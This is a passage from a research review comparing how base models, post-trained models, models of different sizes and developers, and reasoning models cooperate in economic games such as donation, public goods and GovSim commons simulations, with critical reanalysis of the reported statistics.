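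Weak understanding does not explain every base model's behaviour, however. OLMo 3's base model volunteered 83 per cent of the time at the lowest cost and 30 per cent at the highest, while its SFT and Aligned versions responded far less to the cost. Qwen3's base model also volunteered less as the cost rose, from 98 to 82 per cent. These are the two base models that almost never donated in the donation game, yet they joined 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the time in the assurance game. They seem to have cooperated where doing so could benefit them in the current round and defected where it could not, as the capability account predicts for single rounds.

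Post-training still lowered cooperation in these two lineages in some games. In the assurance game, Qwen3's rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 60 per cent after SFT, then rose to 69 per cent in the Aligned version. The standard deviation between runs reached 35 points at one payoff value, probably because some groups settled on everyone joining and others on everyone staying out. Both outcomes are stable because no player gains by switching alone, but everyone earns more if everyone joins. The lower rate is therefore a failure to coordinate on the better outcome, and better understanding of the payoffs does not explain it.

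The answer format may also have hidden some of what base models know, because writing a rationale before choosing is closer to an assistant's work than to continuing a text. When Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities of the action names directly, base models predicted human decisions better than their post-trained counterparts in several of the same model families. Base models won 17 comparisons to none for Llama, 16 to 3 for OLMo, 82 to 15 for Qwen and 5 to 3 for SmolLM. These results make it less likely that base models in general learn nothing about games with a history, although predicting people is a different task from playing well.

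### The effect of a longer record

The largest effect that Liu and colleagues emphasise is that seeing more past rounds lowers cooperation more in post-trained models than in base models. *The Memory Curse* had already shown that some models cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. Liu and colleagues compared games with 40 visible rounds to games with two. Averaged over the six cooperation games, the longer record lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in base models, 8.1 in SFT models and 10.9 in Aligned models.

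Every post-trained checkpoint cooperated less with the longer record, whereas five of the seven base models cooperated slightly more or about the same. In six lineages, the drop was larger after post-training than before it. The exception was InternLM2, where cooperation fell by 7.6 points in the base model, 2.3 in the SFT version and 2.8 in the Aligned version.

The size of the average effect is uncertain because there are only seven lineages. The drop was 6.9 points larger for SFT models than for base models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 13.7 points. The interval for the further change between SFT and Aligned includes zero. Part of the difference between base and post-trained models may also arise simply because post-training makes models respond to the history. A base model that cooperates in 99 per cent of rounds regardless of payoffs is probably not responding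 to the history either, so showing it more rounds would change its behaviour little.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline reinforces itself. A player that responds to a defection by defecting adds another defection to the record that all the players see. If nobody readily returns to cooperation, defections accumulate and the players keep responding to them. Self-play cannot show how much of the decline comes from this feedback, because each checkpoint responds to a history it created.

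To hold the history fixed, the researchers took records from earlier public goods games and asked SFT and Aligned checkpoints for a single decision. Some prompts included the record, while others omitted it but kept the rules and the round number. When the prompt described a 99 per cent chance of another round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16.3 percentage points for SFT models and 22.0 for Aligned models. Both kinds of model contributed in roughly 60 per cent of decisions without a record, compared with about 42 per cent with one. Their low cooperation in long games is therefore partly a reaction to earlier rounds, although the prompts without records were also shorter, which may account for some of the difference.

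### Whether the prompt's objective lowers cooperation

The prompts for repeated games told models to pursue long-run points. Post-trained models may follow instructions better than base models, so they may have defected because they were following that instruction.

But defection was a poor way to pursue long-run points in these games. In the donation game, each player starts a round with 2 points and can give up c points to give b points to each of the other two. If all three give until someone refuses, and nobody gives after that, then giving throughout earns an expected (2 − c + 2b)/(1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round. Refusing at once earns 2 + 2b in the current round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 2 + 2b + 2δ/(1 − δ). Giving does at least as well when δ ≥ c/(2b).

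Across the study's payoff settings, this threshold ranges from 0.42 to 0.91. The prompts stated a 99 per cent chance of another round, so players who wanted points had good reason to try to establish mutual giving in every setting. With c and b both at 0.6, a player earns 2.32 points a round in a group that gives 53 per cent of the time, the base average at that ratio of benefit to cost. A player earns 2.05 points in a group that gives 9 per cent of the time, the Aligned average. The post-trained models therefore did badly if they were trying to maximise long-run points.

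Obedience could still explain the results if the models were short-sighted or expected their partners to defect, because defecting would then seem to them the best way to earn points. Liu and colleagues did not run the same repeated games without the points objective, which would be the cleanest test.

They compared two sets of instructions for a single decision, using identical scripted histories. The first said that the current round was the last. The second gave a 99 per cent chance of another round, said that actions would be visible in future rounds, and set the goal of maximising long-run points. In the common-pool game, the second set raised restraint by 6.2 points in base models, 14.0 in SFT models and 25.1 in Aligned models. In the donation game, it raised giving by about 5 points in both SFT and Aligned models. In the public goods game, it raised SFT contributions by 2.5 points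 and lowered Aligned contributions by 3.9. Because the prompts changed the time horizon and the objective together, the results can't separate their effects, but they make it unlikely that a points objective always pushes post-trained models towards defection.

The final-round decisions also show that these models do not simply maximise their own payoff. In the last round of a public goods game, a player always earns more by keeping the endowment. When the prompt included no record, SFT models still contributed in about 52 per cent of final-round decisions and Aligned models in about 47 per cent.

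### One-shot decisions and later stages of training

Preference optimisation is the stage most likely to reward agreeableness, so its effect beyond that of SFT matters. In one-shot public goods games, Aligned models contributed 8.6 points more than SFT models. The differences in the other one-shot games were smaller on average, ranging from 3.9 points lower in the trust game to 3.5 points higher in the common-pool game, and varied widely between lineages.

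Aligned models lost their one-shot advantage over SFT models once the models interacted. In the repeated public goods game with 40 visible rounds, they contributed 0.8 points less than SFT models on average. In the volunteer's dilemma, they volunteered 2.7 points more than SFT models in a single decision but 7.3 points less in repeated play, and the difference fell in all seven lineages. Testing only isolated choices would overstate how much preference training increases cooperation.

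The appendices give average one-shot cooperation rates for a base model in only one lineage, Nemotron-Cascade, which the study followed through seven stages. After SFT and RLHF, it went through four more rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded following explicit instructions, solving maths problems, passing code tests and repairing software. The table gives average cooperation over five games: public goods, common-pool, donation, volunteer's and assurance. The last column shows how far fitted cooperation falls from the most to the least favourable payoffs when 40 rounds are visible.

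| Stage | One-shot | 2 visible rounds | 40 visible rounds | Payoff response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Qwen3 8B) | 55.4% | 53.8% | 46.0% | 5.3 points |
| SFT | 39.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% | 12.1 points |
| RLHF | 55.9% | 58.3% | 38.6% | 12.6 points |
| Instruction following | 67.1% | 64.5% | 53.1% | 0.8 points |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 65.3% | 54.2% | 6.8 points |
| Code | 61.4% | 60.6% | 53.4% | 12.6 points |
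| Software repair | 62.4% | 62.1% | 52.0% | 12.8 points |

In one-shot decisions, cooperation fell by 15 points after SFT and recovered after RLHF. The largest later rise came after training on instruction following, which rewards models for meeting explicit constraints on their answers and has no obvious connection to generosity. This training also made cooperation less sensitive to payoffs, so the model may have become more indiscriminate. After training on code, sensitivity to payoffs returned to its earlier level, but cooperation in long games stayed well above its level after RLHF.

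The main comparison used the RLHF checkpoint to represent this lineage's Aligned stage, and that checkpoint cooperated the least of all seven with 40 visible rounds. The final checkpoint cooperated 6 points more than the base model in these five games, and at almost the same rate (54.3 against 54.5 per cent) when the trust game is included. The claim that post-training reduces cooperation therefore depends on which checkpoint a researcher compares with the base model. This is only one lineage, and the repeated-game averages come from five runs per setting, but it shows why a single before-and-after comparison can be too coarse.

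### Inside Llama 3 8B

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to look for the effect of post-training inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this list into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion after earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. The researchers kept only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to add up to 100 per cent.

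In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, "Defect" was the more likely answer through roughly the first three quarters of the network. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 per cent near the end, but fell to 39 per cent at the last layer. In the base version, the probability of "Cooperate" passed 60 per cent much earlier, reached about 99 per cent and did not fall afterwards. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the tendency to cooperate is already present after pretraining and that instruction tuning restrains it. They suggest that this tendency comes from the largely cooperative tone of human writing.

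The direction matches the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the same model. Its base checkpoint gave 89 per cent of the time in the donation game, while its Tülu 3 versions rarely gave. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from a single pair of models and the researchers collected it under an earlier protocol that generated prompts without a fixed random seed. The instruction-tuned model's peak was about 80 per cent under that protocol and 95 per cent when they repeated the measurement with fixed prompts. They did not report a repeat for the base model.

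The way the answers were measured is another reason for doubt. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a one-word answer, but the lens measured the first token after the prompt. When allowed to continue the text, the instruction-tuned model began with "Please respond with your answer" instead of an action, so the percentages compare two words that it was not about to write. The prompt also listed "Cooperate" first. In games with neutral labels, the shape of the lens curves depended on which label came first, so the base model's near-certainty could partly reflect the order.

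The researchers then tested whether they could control the choice. They used a direction in the residual stream that they had extracted earlier by averaging the differences between activations on contrasting prompts. At one position in layer 22, they replaced the component along this direction with a series of fixed values. As the value increased from −30 to +30, the probability of "Cooperate" rose steadily from 0 to 92.5 per cent, and the model's text remained fluent. Adding the direction to three layers at every position also worked, but at the stronger settings the model repeated itself.

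This shows that the direction can influence the choice in the instruction-tuned model, but not that instruction tuning created or weakened it, because the researchers did not run the same intervention on the base model. When they repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the new directions were almost identical to one another but nearly perpendicular to the original. Fixing the component along the new direction never raised the probability of "Cooperate" above 51 per cent.

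Cooperation in actual games depended heavily on how the prompt described the prisoner's dilemma. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds when the prompt named the game, and in 51 per cent when the prompt described it neutrally with the same payoffs. When the researchers also changed every payoff x to 2x + 1, which leaves the best choice unchanged, the model cooperated in 100 per cent of rounds. When they then renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square" as well, the rate fell to 72 per cent.

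Three larger instruction-tuned models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round of the named game. With the new action names, their cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. All the models had the same instruction to maximise their own payoff, and removing a sentence that revealed the equilibrium made little difference. The 8-billion-parameter model's near-total defection seems to depend on recognising a famous game. A difference between base and tuned models in the named game may therefore reflect each model's learned responses to the prisoner's dilemma and have little bearing on other dilemmas.

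### Escalation in an early wargame

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Every nation in a simulation used the same model, and each chose from 27 actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers compared GPT-4-Base, which had no instruction or safety training, to four models trained with variants of RLHF: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat.

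In the neutral scenario, which began without any conflict, nuclear strikes made up 7.1 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions and other violent escalation made up 5.7 per cent. GPT-4, its closest post-trained counterpart, took neither kind of action. The nuclear share was about 0.2 per cent for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, and zero for Claude 2.0. The pattern was similar when the scenario opened with an invasion or a cyberattack.

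GPT-3.5, however, had a slightly higher overall escalation score than GPT-4-Base. Rivera and colleagues weighted each action, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing to 60 for a nuclear strike, and averaged the total per nation and day. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 scored 20.9, GPT-4-Base 19.1 and GPT-4 9.8. GPT-3.5's average was also slightly higher than GPT-4-Base's in the other two scenarios, although the differences were within the margin of error. GPT-4-Base took only about half as many actions as GPT-3.5, but nuclear strikes contributed about 11 of its 19 points. They contributed less than one point to GPT-3.5's score, most of which came from milder actions.

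Post-training may have made GPT-4 more peaceful, but the base model may also have been choosing carelessly. A player picking at random from 27 actions would select each one 3.7 per cent of the time, and nuclear actions made up 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's choices, which is not far from what careless choice could produce. One reason the model gave for a nuclear attack ended "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base also played without the history of past actions, which the researchers removed to fit its shorter context window, though it still received summaries of their consequences.

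The wargame and the donation game also measure different things. Safety training teaches models to avoid obviously harmful acts such as a nuclear strike, but withholding a donation in an abstract game does no obvious harm. The same training could therefore make a model both less violent and less generous. Since the models date from 2023, the experiment is mainly useful as an early warning that a base model's behaviour in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another.

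### Changes in perspective-taking

Post-training may affect cooperation indirectly, by changing how well a model understands other players. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports the false-belief accuracy of 17 open models at different stages of training. In each story, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The model has to predict where the first character thinks the object is or will look for it. The right answer is the old location if the first character was away during the move, and the new one if that character saw it. The researchers varied these features and the order in which the story mentioned the locations, producing 192 versions of 12 stories.

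The odds of a correct answer were about 1.4 times as high for instruction-tuned models as for base models, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 58 per cent. For models with reasoning training, the odds were about 2.1 times as high as for base models, which would raise accuracy from 50 to 68 per cent. In both cases, the plausible effects ranged from almost no improvement to a much larger one.

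The gains depended on the wording of the question. Models did better on false beliefs when the question said that the character "thinks" the object is somewhere, and worse when it said that the character goes to get it. For true beliefs, the pattern reversed. This is probably because people often write "she thinks" when she is wrong, so the word suggests a mistaken belief. Instruction tuning reduced the effect of wording for false beliefs, whereas reasoning training increased it.

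The researchers also followed OLMo 2, a predecessor of the OLMo 3 models in the cooperation study, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO improved the smaller models' answers about false beliefs. Post-training did little to improve answers about true beliefs, and it clearly lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on them. A model that gets better at spotting mistaken beliefs but worse at recognising correct ones has not become generally better at understanding other people.

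Better perspective-taking could help explain why InternLM2 distinguished between games only after post-training, since the value of joining a project depends on what the other players will do. Better perspective-taking could also lead a model to predict that others will defect, and so to defect first. Neither study measured both false-belief accuracy and cooperation in the same checkpoints, so the link between perspective-taking and cooperation remains a conjecture.

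## Comparing sizes, generations and developers

The seven lineages that Liu and colleagues compared all have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the comparison cannot show whether larger models cooperate more. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A clean test would train models of different sizes on the same text and with the same post-training. Researchers have mostly compared released models instead, and developers usually change the training recipe along with the size.

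Open families such as Llama 3 come fairly close to a clean test of the effect of size, because one developer trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in a similar way. Commercial models are harder to compare by size because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their main models. Names like Nano, Mini, Haiku and Flash show only that a model is a cheaper member of its line. A developer may also train a small model on a larger one's answers or tune it for speed, so the two can differ in more than size. Models from different generations or developers differ in even more ways. Comparing them can show that size alone does not explain a difference, but cannot identify the cause.

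### Five agents and a lake

Larger models did better in an influential early experiment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good.

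The group can catch 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, which gives each agent 10 tons a month and 120 over the year. If every agent takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each finishes with 20. But a single agent gains by taking slightly too much. If one agent catches 11 tons and the others catch 10 each, the remaining 49 tons grow to 98, so the group must catch 2 tons less the next month to refill the lake. If the agents share that cut equally, each loses 0.4 tons. The overfisher is then 0.6 tons ahead, and the other four have lost 1.6 tons between them.

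Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this game and in two others with the same mathematics, one about grazing sheep and one about polluting a river. GPT-4o preserved the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen 110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 7 per cent. The smaller models in the main results never did.

This looks like an effect of size, although larger models did not always do better than smaller ones in the same family. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet failed in every run, while Opus, the largest of the three, succeeded in almost half. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 both exhausted the resource in the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to models being unable to work out how a catch would affect the group in the long term. If they are right, GovSim mainly measures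 cooperative competence.

### Restraint or arithmetic?

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishing game three times with each of the original models they retested. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o again lasted 12 months, while GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and the Llama models lasted one or two. Of the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months and GPT-4o mini lasted one.

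GPT-4o mini's agents seem to have failed by splitting the fish evenly, not through greed. Each finished with exactly 20 tons, so each must have taken a fifth of the lake's 100 tons in the first month. That was a fair split among five, but it left no fish to breed.

Curvo and colleagues also repeated a test from the original study. They added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The table shows how many months the lake lasted on average.

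| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 |

The sentence gives each agent a number, but it also prompts the agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, which is a moral argument as much as a calculation. GPT-4o's results suggest that the number mattered, because its agents caught more fish with the sentence than without it, and an appeal to restraint should not increase the catch. Each agent caught 71 tons over the year without the sentence, or about 6 tons a month, and 116 tons with it, or nearly 10 a month.

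Small models also held back when another agent had worked out the limit. In a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, a single GPT-4o mini agent overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a sustainable one. The lake lasted all 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted, and with three GPT-4o mini agents the lake collapsed in the first month, before discussion could help. But when one GPT-4o mini agent was grouped with four GPT-4 Turbo agents instead, the lake lasted less than four months on average.

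But arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the game as a shared house where rubbish piles up and the agents must spend effort to remove it. The mathematics stayed the same, but GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models lasted 12 months without any hint. The researchers suggest that the models respond more strongly to losses than to gains, and note that some agents discussed taking turns, as housemates do. A simpler possibility is that the obvious response to rubbish is to clear it away, which is also the sustainable choice, whereas the obvious response to fish is to catch them. Either way, exhausting the lake is poor evidence that a small model is not disposed to cooperate.

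### Newer models in a commons

By September 2026, several small models could sustain a similar resource without the extra sentence. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) kept the five agents and the doubling stock but added a survival rule. Each agent needs 7 units a round, from its catch or its savings, and drops out permanently if it falls short. The table covers the version with ample resources, in which agents could talk but not pass binding laws. A run counts as a success if it reaches round 12 and no agent has dropped out. Each model had five runs.

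| Model | Successful runs | Average rounds reached | Rounds in which the group overfished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 10.0 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 2.6 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 11.0 | 21% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 8.4 | 23% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 12.0 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 12.0 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 11.8 | 7% |

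Larger models were not consistently better. Sonnet did much better than Haiku, but Mistral Small succeeded in three of five runs and Mistral Large in none. Mistral Large failed in the opposite way to the 2024 models. Its groups never overfished, and the lake always survived, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were left at the end. Mistral Large would have had a perfect score on GovSim's survival rate, which measures only whether the resource survives.

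GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Its agents had equal total catches and used exactly 70 per cent of the sustainable yield, as they would if each had taken 7 units, the amount needed to survive, in every round. Together they would then take 35 of the 50 units that the lake can replace. A model could therefore succeed by catching only what it needs, without calculating a sustainable harvest or caring about the others. GPT-5.4 Mini failed all five runs of a harder version, in which the lake's capacity fell until it could replace only 32.5 units a round and the agents had to save early to survive.

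The crudest kind of overfishing, in which a single agent takes more than the whole group's sustainable share, has nearly disappeared. Rehm found it in at most about 1 per cent of decisions. Newer models may be better at planning, or their post-training may have made them more cautious. Their training data may also have included descriptions of GovSim, which was public by 2024.

When the group could pass binding laws, such as catch limits, Haiku went from no successful runs to four out of five and Sonnet rose from three to five, but Mistral Small dropped from three to one. Like the extra sentence in GovSim, an agreed limit can make a model look cooperative even if it empties the lake without one.

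### Similar skill, different cooperation

A commons game rewards selfish players who plan well, so it is hard to separate competence from disposition in the results. Affonso separated the two better by giving 25 models 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, coordination games and guessing games. The cooperation rates come from ten of these: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared harvest, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The supplementary table defines the rates as averages over all ten games, although one figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma results.

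The experiment had several of the controls that a fair comparison needs. Affonso labelled the actions with random pairs of letters, changed the order of the options from round to round, and used no system prompt to set a persona. But he did not test alternative stories or goals at scale.

Scores for coordination ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for strategic depth, which measure how many steps ahead a model reasons, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso compares the spread of different measures by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gives 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. The same calculation on the 25 published cooperation rates gives about 0.5. Models with broadly similar skill therefore cooperate at very different rates, which is evidence against the view that cooperation simply comes with capability.

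Affonso reports a 48-fold difference between the least cooperative model, GPT-5 Nano, and the most cooperative, Claude Opus 4.6. That ratio depends heavily on how close the lowest rate is to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3 per cent of the time instead of 1.5, the ratio would have been half as large, although the gap between the two rates would have shrunk by only 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the rates for the three developers with the most models, leaving out two variants with extended reasoning.

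| Developer | Smaller models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0%; Opus 4.5: 70.4%; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%; Opus 4.6: 71.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5%; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% | GPT-4.1: 53.7%; GPT-5.3: 23.0%; GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5%; Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7% |

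A model with a high cooperation rate is not necessarily generous in other ways. The models that often cooperated did not ask for less when they bargained. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only 19.9 per cent of rounds, but its trust-game score of 0.59 was slightly above the average for Anthropic's models.

### Size and unequal opponents

Within a generation, OpenAI's larger models cooperated more. GPT-4.1 Mini's cooperation rate was 23 points above GPT-4.1 Nano's, and GPT-5 Mini's was 5 points above GPT-5 Nano's. These four models played the same opponents, so the comparisons are reasonably fair. The effect appears even larger among Anthropic's models, with a gap of about 30 points between Haiku and the frontier models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at almost the same rate.

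Most comparisons between the table's two columns are not like for like. The 16 smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and programs with fixed strategies such as tit for tat, with five trials of each pairing. The nine frontier models played only the programs, with one trial each. A model that responds to its partner's behavior will cooperate more often with more cooperative partners, even if its disposition is the same.

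Differences in opponents' behaviour could account for around half of the apparent effect of size in the Claude comparison. Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku 4.5's. Affonso also reports how often each model cooperated after each of its partner's moves. Applying those rates to the mix of moves that Opus faced would raise Haiku's cooperation to about 51 per cent and reduce the gap between the models from about 32 points to 17. Using Haiku's mix for both would reduce it to 12 points. This adjustment may go too far, because many of the programs reward cooperation, so Opus's own cooperation partly explains why its opponents cooperated more.

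Size is also a poor predictor of cooperation across developers. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, cooperated about half as often as Mistral's Ministral, with 14 billion.

### Opposite trends across generations

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative from one generation to the next. Affonso reports a 33-fold decline, but that figure comes from comparing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller tier. Within the Mini tier, the cooperation rate fell eightfold, from 50.3 per cent to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent. Within the Nano tier, it fell tenfold, from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent. The decline is one of the study's firmest results because all five models faced the same opponents and played hundreds of games each.

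Affonso warns that an organisation upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects "33 times more frequently". The published rates imply a much smaller, though still large, increase in defection, from about 50 per cent of rounds to about 94 per cent.

Google's Flash models moved in the opposite direction, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 in Gemini 3. Because the two companies' small models diverged, greater capability cannot always push cooperation the same way, and something about each company's training must have mattered as well. The trends do not show which change was responsible, since a new generation can combine a new base model, new text and new kinds of reasoning training.

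The frontier models do not continue either trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated far less than GPT-4.1, but the rate rose most of the way back with GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. With only 56 to 90 games per model, the margins of error are roughly 6 to 10 points, too small to explain swings of 20 points or more. A developer's previous model is therefore a poor guide to how its next one will play.

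### Does the developer matter more than size?

Affonso concludes that the developer's identity explains more of the variance in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation does. The supporting table gives only averages and ranges for each developer. Affonso did not formally test the differences between developers because there were too few models from each.

A rough calculation from the 25 published rates does not support the conclusion. Grouping the models by their seven developers accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average. Dividing the models into nine frontier models and 16 smaller ones accounts for 36 per cent, while a random division would account for only 4. The model's tier therefore predicts cooperation about as well as the developer does, with two categories instead of seven, though part of the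 tier's apparent effect comes from the difference in opponents.

The developer effect also comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Without its six models, the developer accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variance among the remaining 19, which is less than the 28 per cent that random grouping would give. Affonso found a similar pattern in the words that models used to explain their moves. Anthropic's models resembled one another, while OpenAI's tended to be closer to other companies' models than to one another. Once Affonso removed Anthropic, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different ones.

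Affonso suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model to critique and revise its answers against written principles, produces more consistent behaviour than other companies' use of RLHF. This is possible and would support the post-training account. But Anthropic's models also share pretraining choices that outsiders cannot observe, and Affonso acknowledges that comparing released models cannot identify the cause.

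### Rankings that change with the game

If developers gave their models stable dispositions, the models should rank similarly in other experiments. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in a public goods game. Five copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and every contributed token returned 0.32 tokens to each player. In the basic version, the agents could not communicate or be punished. The table adds Affonso's rates for the three models that both studies tested.

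| Model | Decisions with any contribution | Average share of tokens contributed | Affonso's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 50% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 50% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 60% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 42% | 31.0% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 8% | Not tested |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The headline rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent that gives one token scores the same as one that gives all 20. Claude scored 100 per cent, although it usually gave half its tokens. If five agents contribute 10 tokens each, each finishes the round with 26, compared with 20 if nobody contributes and 32 if everyone contributes everything. Gemini was more cooperative than Claude when measured by the amount contributed, but in Affonso's games its cooperation rate was less than half of Claude's.

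When Seyedin and colleagues repeated the version without communication in another experiment, Gemini's rate fell from 96 to 55.5 per cent and Grok's from 16 to 4.5 per cent. Each condition had only five trials, so a few groups that start badly can change the average a lot. Differences of 10 or 20 points between models in this study may therefore mean little, though the gap between Claude and Qwen is too large to dismiss.

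Even the largest differences between models depended on the rules, which suggests that neither Grok nor Qwen has a fixed disposition to refuse cooperation. Full communication raised Grok's cooperation to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent. Grok cooperated in every round once a manager could punish and reward the players. When groups of five different models elected a manager, cooperation reached 99 to 100 per cent in every combination, including those with Qwen. Without the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the combinations with Qwen.

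Labels such as "Qwen" also cover models that behave very differently. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of Gao and Raffo's games, Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated in 49.4 per cent of Affonso's, and Qwen Plus contributed nothing. These results do not contradict one another, because the models, payoffs and prompts all differed, but they make it hard to say that the developer's models have a typical level of cooperation.

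Claude Haiku's cooperation varies almost as much. Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 40 per cent of Affonso's rounds and emptied Rehm's lake within a few rounds. *M-CARE* reports that Haiku, apparently the same version, had a cooperation rate of 95 per cent with no strategic instructions and 20 per cent when the prompt told it to compete. That 75-point drop is larger than the gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models.

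## Comparing models with and without extended reasoning

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, but researchers can vary how much a single model reasons before it chooses. If cooperation came from general capability, extra reasoning should increase it, at least where cooperating is to the model's advantage. But in most experiments, reasoning has reduced cooperation, most clearly in single decisions.

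### Two ways to add reasoning

The simplest method is to change the prompt. A researcher can ask a model to write out its reasoning before it chooses (chain-of-thought prompting) or to reconsider a choice it has already made (reflection). The model's parameters stay the same, so differences in size or training cannot explain a change in behaviour. But the prompt and the answer format change, and either can shift cooperation by itself.

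The alternative is to compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model. This tests reasoning as developers build it, but controls for fewer other differences between the models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, which was released seven months later. They assume that the two have similar training data and architecture, which outsiders cannot check. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, which allow a more controlled comparison because users can switch extended thinking on or off in the same model.

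### Prompted reasoning in a public goods game

Li and Shirado first gave GPT-4o a single decision in a four-player public goods game. It could keep 100 points or contribute them all to a pool that would double. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. With 15 reasoning steps, the rate fell to 33 per cent, and most of the drop came with the first five or six steps. Reflection also lowered the rate, to roughly 40 per cent.

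In one five-step answer, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared them, and ended by "maximizing self-interest". Comparing the payoffs makes it easy to see the gain from keeping the points. Longer chains of reasoning made little further difference, so the comparison may matter more than the amount of reasoning.

Reflection is harder to interpret because asking a model to reconsider can imply that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o's first answer was almost always to contribute, so nearly any change to that answer would have lowered cooperation, whether or not the model had reasoned better.

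### Five pairs of models

The researchers then compared five pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials of each. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 100 points each and decide whether to give them all to the other player, who receives double the amount. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who starts with none and cannot influence the split. The table gives the results without reasoning first, then with it.

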